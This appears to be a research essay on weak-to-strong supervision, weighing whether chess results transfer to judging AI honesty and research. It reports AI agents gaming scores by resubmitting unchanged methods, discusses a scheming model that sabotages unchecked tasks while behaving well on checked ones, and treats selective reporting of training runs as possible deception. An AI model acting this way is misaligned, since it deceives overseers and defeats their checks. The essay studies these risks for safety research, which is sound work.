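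In the natural sciences, known answers are expensive to collect. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. The work cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. The chess trust function worked best with 50,000 labelled examples, which would cost about $41 million at that price.

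Models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. Many questions asked for a number or a written explanation, so guessing would score lower than on a two-option test. The experts were much better than the models at telling which of their own predictions to trust. Their accuracy was about 5% on the results they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

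That difference matters for weak supervision because several methods keep only the labels in which the supervisor is most confident. This filter could select a small set of good labels from the experts' forecasts, but it would hardly improve the labels from the models' forecasts. A filter based on a model's internal activations might work better than one based on its stated confidence, as it did in chess.

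None of these studies trains a strong model on a weak model's forecasts, but Wen, Si and colleagues have most of what such an experiment needs. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 on the same past results, and the models reached 53.7% and 77.0% respectively. GPT-3.5 could serve as the weak supervisor, with GPT-4.1's score as the ceiling. If GPT-4.1 were trained on GPT-3.5's predictions instead of the real results, it would need to reach about 65.4% to recover half the gap between them (a PGR of 0.5). A somewhat better supervisor would make the test more informative, because GPT-3.5 is close to guessing.

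### Choosing what to study

A researcher also has to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight machine-learning problems. The model being tested describes experiments in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and reports back, which limits how much programming skill affects the score. The researchers then compare the computing time the model and a human expert need to reach the same result. The best model, again Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert on each problem. The estimated ratio of expert to model computing time was 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

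Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that would be easy to score. On four of them, they also hid the scoring rule, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. The ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the rule visible. The experiment is still useful for studying carry-over because it takes away the model's clear objective but lets researchers score the result, much as an altered game could.

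*TasteVal* also shows that measured results are less exact than chess answers. The researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecast would have an error of at least 0.21 on their scale. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61, about a third of which was noise that no forecaster could remove. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured the variation between runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

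Other tests have to rely on weaker ground truth:

- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose, forecast and rank 415 experiments, and then attempted all of them. The forecasts were better than a base rate. But following the agents' rankings was not clearly better than choosing whichever experiment they had written down first. AI models judged which experiments were valuable, so the test could share their blind spots.
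- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas. This measures agreement with the research community, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. The researchers checked for that with blinded expert reviews, in which the proposals that matched no human paper did worst.
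- *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores judgements of how innovative a paper is against an index built from publication data. A model could do well by predicting which papers attract attention.

The more a test resembles judging research quality, the more its answers depend on other people's opinions.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

Honesty and harm have benchmarks too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

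Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and got back scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the improvement over the untrained model, as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect result.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore had to close some of the gap on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

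The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success), with 82% for deception. Each figure is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

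The more important test used one further benchmark per failure, which the agents never saw. The leading method beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark in all ten cases. For the remaining tests, the researchers selected the leading method with the best held-out score. Its advantage persisted when they applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. It also did better in almost all the automated audits, which were conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The audits had played no part in the selection.

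When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the result did not generalize to other measures of the same failure, so there is little reason to expect a method tuned only on chess to work on honesty. Tuning on several dissimilar tasks looks more promising. However, the benchmarks in this study all measured one kind of failure, so the result doesn't show that tuning on a varied set of games would be enough.

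This was not weak-to-strong training, because no weak model supplied labels and the score doesn't involve a supervisor. The agents were far more capable than the models they trained, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, whereas people supervising a model more capable than themselves are in the reverse position. The agents also weren't allowed to train the models on their own text or any larger model's, so the improvements did not come from copying a better-behaved model.

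Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are also proxies. They contrast these ten failures with problems such as finding out what a model really knows, which have no benchmark to improve on. They define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. A research report that gives the best training run and leaves out the other 39 might not count as deception, since every sentence in it could be true. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model as the judge.

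### How far the answers reach

Expert-graded tests depend on experts being right where non-experts are wrong. The study by Wen, Si and colleagues allows a rare check of this, because experiments had already settled which idea in each pair was better. The experts' majority vote was right on 49% of the 45 pairs they judged, so a forecaster that got every pair right would have scored 49% if the researchers had used that vote as ground truth.

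Agreement among the experts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it could pass for shared professional judgement. The average expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time. These were difficult pairs, and experts are surely more reliable on questions in surgery or law, where they can apply established knowledge. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about using their opinions to grade new research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may also share biases with other reviewers.

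When experts judge the answers, a test is limited by their judgement, even if they are good. Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. In chess, by contrast, the engine Stockfish can correct a grandmaster.

Unlike expert opinion, measured results can show that a model predicts experiments better than experts do. But somebody has to think of the experiment, run it and choose a measure of success, whereas Stockfish can label a chess position that nobody has considered. And although a measured result can show that one training method scored higher than another, it can't show whether the benchmark was worth improving or whether the result was reported honestly.

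## Too optimistic, uninformative, or a bound

Expert-graded tasks, finished experiments and safety benchmarks are closer than chess to judging honesty or research, but none of them provides scores for cases where even experts miss what is wrong. Researchers have to draw conclusions about those cases from tasks they can score, and people disagree about which conclusions a game can support.

### Are game scores too high?

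The argument that they are goes like this:

1. Exact answers, full information, fixed rules and an agreed goal each make weak supervision easier.
2. Chess has all four, while judgements of honesty, harm and research quality lack at least some of them.
3. Nothing else about chess makes weak supervision harder.
4. So a method will score higher on chess than on those judgements.

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the essay that proposed sandwiching, comes close to this view. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. But the rules determine who won, and training on wins and losses is enough to bring out the program's full ability, so there is hardly any problem of telling it what people want. She recommends working on fuzzy tasks such as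 health advice, where no simple formula can provide the training signal. As a rule of thumb, if a model can become superhuman at a task without human feedback or demonstrations, the task probably isn't fuzzy enough.

Cotra wrote this before the 2023 weak-to-strong study, and her objection only partly applies to it. AlphaGo Zero trained on the true result of every game, whereas a weak-to-strong chess student trains on a weaker model's moves, many of them wrong. Researchers do this to restore some of the difficulty that the rules remove, but they still use the true answers to score students and choose methods.

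The third premise is the weakest. In 2023, naive training recovered more of the gap on language tasks than on chess, and more on chess than on the ChatGPT preferences. The language tasks also had agreed answers, so exactness may still help, but their lead over chess shows that other differences, such as what the student learned in pretraining or how many answers it can choose from, can matter more.

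The argument predicts chess's lead over preferences, but the lead is weak support for it, because chess would come out ahead about half the time even if exactness made no difference. Some of the lead may also come from the scoring, since errors that the human labels share with the supervisor can lower the PGR of a student that has learned the task well.

A narrower claim has better evidence, that chess scores are too optimistic as predictions for tasks where the student can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to the prompt but kept the questions and answers the same, naive training recovered almost none of the performance gap.

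### A score can be wrong when the ranking is right

Suppose every method's PGR is 0.3 higher on chess than on honesty. The chess scores would be far too high as forecasts for honesty, but the method that scores best on chess would still be the best one for honesty.

Computer vision has a long record on this question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines what researchers may conclude from ImageNet, for years the main measure of progress in image recognition. It borrows its approach from psychological testing, where a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions that researchers have to state and defend.

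ImageNet supports conclusions about how models rank much better than conclusions about their scores. When researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet also brought similar gains on a different image dataset, ImageNot.

Rankings of models are less reliable on tasks further from the original test. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying images from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't consistently do better. For some tasks, changing the training data helped where a better model design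 did not.

These tasks all involve sorting pictures, so they are much more alike than chess and honesty are. The record for weak-to-strong methods is also mixed. Trust functions performed best on chess, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but bootstrapping, the best method on chess in 2023, did not improve results for preferences.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also distinguish two kinds of generalization. Researchers can support generalizing from one benchmark to others by running more tests. Generalizing from benchmarks to the task itself requires reasons to think that the benchmarks capture what matters about the task. ImageNet is a flawed test of image classification, since about 20% of its pictures have more than one plausible label, but it does test image classification. Chess puzzles don't test honesty, because they involve no speaker, no belief and nobody to mislead. More chess data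 can show more precisely how a training method behaves on chess, but it can't show that chess captures what matters about honesty.

### When nobody can check the real task

A more sceptical position holds that game results tell us nothing about the tasks that matter:

1. A success on games is evidence about honesty only if methods that work on games are more likely to work on honesty.
2. To find out whether they are, someone has to evaluate the results on honesty or have a theory that predicts them.
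3. For the hardest cases, nobody can evaluate the results, and nobody has such a theory.
4. So game results are uninformative about those cases.

Bowkis and colleagues provide much of the support for the second and third premises. They distinguish the *true task*, which people want an agent to do, from a *training proxy*, which is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does well on the proxy may have learned what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, it may have learned only to predict their results. Directly measuring how well the training generalizes requires evaluating the agent on the true task.

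They think researchers could solve this problem either by developing a theory of generalization good enough to make the measurement unnecessary or by getting better at evaluating the true task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives a reason why some cases may remain impossible to measure. Feedback that is both direct and safe is often unavailable. Giving a patient a new drug shows directly what it does but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in a body. A company that trains AI to make money can try it and look at the profits, but nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Griffin says only that alignment "might not" have any reasonably safe feedback.

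In these terms, a chess experiment is a petri dish because it is very safe and very indirect. But Griffin is writing about catastrophic failures, while many questions about honesty have feedback that is both safe and direct. For example, if a research report leaves out 39 training runs, someone with access to the computing logs can find them.

Neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Griffin goes as far as the fourth step. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks with known answers, which would be pointless if nothing could be learned from them. The sceptical argument has a gap between its second premise and its conclusion. Without results from the hardest cases, nobody can measure carry-over to them directly, but there may still be indirect evidence.

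Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, proposes a way to get evidence about how a model would do on problems people can't check. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. He gives weak-to-strong research as a central example of this approach.

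Games can test this kind of inference because an engine can also check level 3. In the 2023 chess results, models trained on easy puzzles often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or more, but not on those rated above 2000. People who could check only the middle range would have wrongly expected the gains to continue.

Carlsmith points out that his proposal doesn't work for a *scheming* model, one that pursues power and deliberately misleads the people testing it. Such a model could do honest work on the levels people can check (1 and 2) and sabotage level 3. He would therefore combine these tests with methods for detecting scheming, including tools that examine the model's internals. Existing chess experiments don't test for this problem, since the student has nothing to gain by behaving differently where nobody can check.

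He also suggests creating artificial worlds to get answers to questions that normally have none. Researchers could simulate a small civilization, ask AI systems to forecast its future, and then run the simulation to check the forecasts. The question would have an exact answer, as in a game, but the forecaster would have to weigh many causes, as people do when they argue about politics or the future.

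### Could a general method or a human-level researcher get around the problem?

Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people tackle problems whose outcomes nobody can grade. If a method worked on every kind of task, people could use it on honesty without checking the results there. But it is hard to know whether a method is that general, because researchers can test it only on tasks with known answers. It could pass every available test and still fail where a supervisor's mistakes go unnoticed.

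Their own results on transfer were mixed, as described earlier. They advise future teams to search for methods on several domains at once and then test them on new datasets. This should filter out methods that depend on the quirks of one dataset, but it can't filter out those that depend on something all gradable tasks share.

Leike argues for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) because people may never have to supervise a superintelligence directly. They need to build an AI researcher that they can trust and that is about as good at alignment research as they are. If humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, this researcher could too. People could understand its work because alignment research is their own field. On this view, people can evaluate the tasks they must supervise first, so the third premise of the sceptical argument matters much less.

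Leike also counts weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can now measure progress, in this case with PGR. Automated researchers could therefore start there. Where they lack good judgement about what to study, they could try many ideas, let people filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

Repeating an experiment helps guard against chance results, but it doesn't correct a flawed measure of honesty used in every repetition. Bowkis and colleagues would also dispute that people can reliably judge human-level work, since scientists have often misjudged research by other humans, as with the luminiferous aether.

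Other critics are concerned about future models. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, says the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will do on it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

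Leike largely agrees. He calls current alignment work "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Without that, he expects the work to feel like trying to improve on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. In mathematics, a proof checker could replace the human reader if a model produced a proof that people couldn't read.

Leike's best guess is that his team's techniques haven't made progress on hard fuzzy tasks because the fuzzy tasks with labels don't benefit from reasoning, which leaves the techniques nothing to improve. If so, the fuzzy tasks that researchers can score may be poor stand-ins for the ones they can't. A method that fails on a labelled fuzzy task might still help with judging research, where reasoning probably matters a lot. Replacing chess with a labelled judgement task therefore wouldn't necessarily make a test more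 realistic.

### What would justify a transfer

Medicine and economics face the same problem of *external validity*, or how far a result holds outside the study's setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers mostly list "threats", or reasons a result might not transfer, and rarely state "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it would. Researchers who cite threats look prudent, but stating an assumption explicitly exposes them to criticism.

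The discussion of games has the same imbalance. Listing differences between chess and honesty is much easier than saying what would have to be true for a result to carry over despite them.

Pearl and Bareinboim study *transportability*, or when researchers can use an experiment in one population to work out an effect in another population that they can only observe. One simple approach is to measure the effect separately in different groups, then reweight the results by each group's share of the new population.

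Here is how that might look for weak supervision. Suppose a method corrects 60% of a supervisor's careless mistakes but only 10% of its systematic ones. In a game, 80% of the supervisor's mistakes are careless. On honesty, only 30% are. The share of all mistakes that the method corrects is then

- in the game: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%
- on honesty: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

The game result overstates the benefit by a factor of two, but it is still useful because the second line uses correction rates measured in the game. The calculation is valid only if the method corrects each kind of mistake at the same rate in both domains and we know the mix of mistakes on honesty. Checking either condition requires some honesty questions with trustworthy answers.

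Without such answers, the effect may not be *identifiable*. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity identifiable if all the models that fit both the assumptions and the data give it the same value. The effect in Li and Cai's coin-toss example is not identifiable, because the same data fit one case where weak supervision helped and another where it did harm.

### The extrapolator's circle

Needing answers from the target leads to a problem that philosophers of science call the *extrapolator's circle*. According to Reiss (2017), it arises when a model system differs from the target in important ways and the target is harder to study. In animal toxicity tests, for example, a substance that is harmless to the animal might still poison people if the animal's digestive system differs from ours. To be sure that the animal is a good model, researchers would need to know a lot about how people react,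 and by then they might not need the animal.

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, argues that the relevance of the original evidence is a matter of degree. The evidence stays relevant as long as changing it would change the conclusion or people's confidence in that conclusion. An extrapolation succeeds only if its conclusion is accurate, well justified and the kind people wanted, and if the original evidence still contributes to it.

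Suppose a team has 500 honesty questions with trusted answers. It could use them to check whether chess results carry over to honesty, but it could also train a student on weak labels and test it directly on the 500 questions. If the student gets 75% right, the standard error is about 2 points, so a gain of 10 points would be easy to see. The chess result would then add little. Without trusted answers, the chess result would be almost the only evidence, but the team couldn't check whether it applies to honesty.

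*External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* (2022) argues that extrapolations don't have to escape the circle, at least when they are predictions, because we already have a satisfactory account of when such predictions are good. Khosrowi would grant that existing accounts provide valid forms of argument, but he objects that somebody still has to support the assumptions, and the circle returns when they try.

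He also points out that people can ask whether an intervention has any effect in the new setting, whether it has the same effect, or exactly how large the effect is. Predicting the size generally requires stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be some effect. So "this method will help somewhat with honesty" is easier to support from chess than "this method will recover half the gap on honesty".

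### What a game score could bound

Results from a game might limit what a score on honesty could be, even if they can't be used to predict it. Carlsmith wants researchers to test oversight techniques where they know the answers. This fits the idea, but he doesn't claim that the results set a bound.

If judging honesty is harder than chess in every respect that affects a method, the method can't do better on honesty than on chess. Its chess score is then an upper bound on its honesty score, and the difficulty of chess is a lower bound on the difficulty of judging honesty. Failure on chess would then rule the method out for honesty. Success would be less informative, because the method's honesty score could be anything from terrible to equally good.

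A *lower bound on performance* would guarantee that the method does at least as well on honesty as on chess. That guarantee holds only if honesty is the easier task in every respect that matters.

Nobody has established whether honesty is harder or easier than chess for weak-to-strong training. Hidden information, disputed labels and human mistakes that are easy to imitate make honesty harder, but language models have read far more about honesty than about chess tactics, which may make it easier. When each task is harder in some way, neither score bounds the other. In the 2023 study, chess results would have failed as an upper bound for language tasks, because the best naive results on language tasks were higher than those on chess.

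Using PGR adds another complication. Even if a task is harder in every respect, its PGR can be higher:

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 50 | 70 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Harder task | 50 | 60 | 65 | 0.67 |

The student is less accurate on the harder task, but so is the ceiling model. The gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling shrinks proportionally more than the student's gain over the supervisor, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) rises even though the student's accuracy falls. A bound on accuracy is therefore not a bound on PGR.

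A failure also can't rule anything out unless the test was fair. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a well-known case from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers submitted 160 models that used 15 years of surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff.

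The low scores may only reflect the limits of this attempt. To conclude that nobody can predict such outcomes well, we would need to know that the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough, and the surveys measured the things that matter.

The same mistake could happen with weak supervision. One example is the confidence loss, which its developers considered practical only when there are few possible answers. If someone used it on chess anyway and it failed, the cause might be the number of legal moves, which wouldn't be a problem for a yes-or-no question about honesty.

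We can draw two weaker conclusions whichever task is harder. If a method fails in a properly run experiment, then it doesn't work everywhere. A single success shows that an effect is possible, as the 2023 results did for a student surpassing the supervisor whose labels it copies. We can't infer from either conclusion how likely a method is to work on honesty.

### How much one chess result should change an estimate

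Probabilities can express the range between "no information" and "a strict bound". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone thinks a new method has a 30% chance of working on a real honesty task. They also think it has a 90% chance of succeeding on chess if it works on the honesty task, and a 60% chance if it doesn't.

If the method succeeds on chess, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it works on honesty as

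(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If it fails on chess, the probability is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.03 / 0.31 ≈ 0.10

Success on a rule-bound problem raises the estimated chance that a method works on honesty by 9 percentage points, while failure lowers it by 20. Failure changes the estimate more because it is four times as likely for a method that doesn't work on honesty as for one that does, whereas success is unsurprising either way.

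Each position in the dispute corresponds to different probabilities of success on chess:

| Assumption | Chance of chess success if the method works on honesty | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess is somewhat easier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Chess is uninformative | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chess sets a strict upper bound | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 |
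| Chess sets a strict lower bound | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Chess favours methods that exploit exact answers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

Even with a strict upper bound, success only raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.42. In the last row, success on chess lowers the estimate. This could happen if researchers let an AI agent search through thousands of methods and keep the one with the best score. On code, that might be a method that runs unit tests, which is useless for honesty.

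The sceptical position requires the two chances to be exactly equal. That would be surprising, because the same learning process is at work in both domains. But the two chances could easily be so close that the difference hardly matters.

Success on many board games may not add much to success on one, because the games share exact answers, full information and fixed rules. With the numbers in the first row, ten successes would raise the estimate from 30% to 96% if each game were independent evidence. If the method succeeded on all ten because of those shared features, the other nine would add nothing to the first, and the estimate should stay at 39%. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar warning about safety research. Ten papers may all suggest a new AI system isn't scheming, but if they share one mistaken assumption, treating them as independent makes the system look much safer than it is.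 An eleventh game that hides some of the pieces from the supervisor would be more informative than another ordinary board game.

A small update can still save money. Suppose researchers have 20 methods, six of which would work on an honesty task that only expensive experts can grade. With the numbers in the first row, a chess test would remove about six methods, of which on average only 0.6 would have worked on the honesty task. The experts would then have about 14 methods to test instead of 20. More than half of those 14 would still fail, so the chess test couldn't replace the experts.

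Researchers could estimate the two chances instead of guessing them. They could take methods that fail on an expert-graded task and count how many succeed on chess, then do the same for methods that pass the expert-graded task. Ten methods in each group would be too few, because an estimated rate of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.15. A larger sample is realistic because AI agents can now produce and test methods cheaply. The rates would apply to judgements that experts can grade. Researchers would still have to assume that the rates are similar for judgements that nobody can grade.
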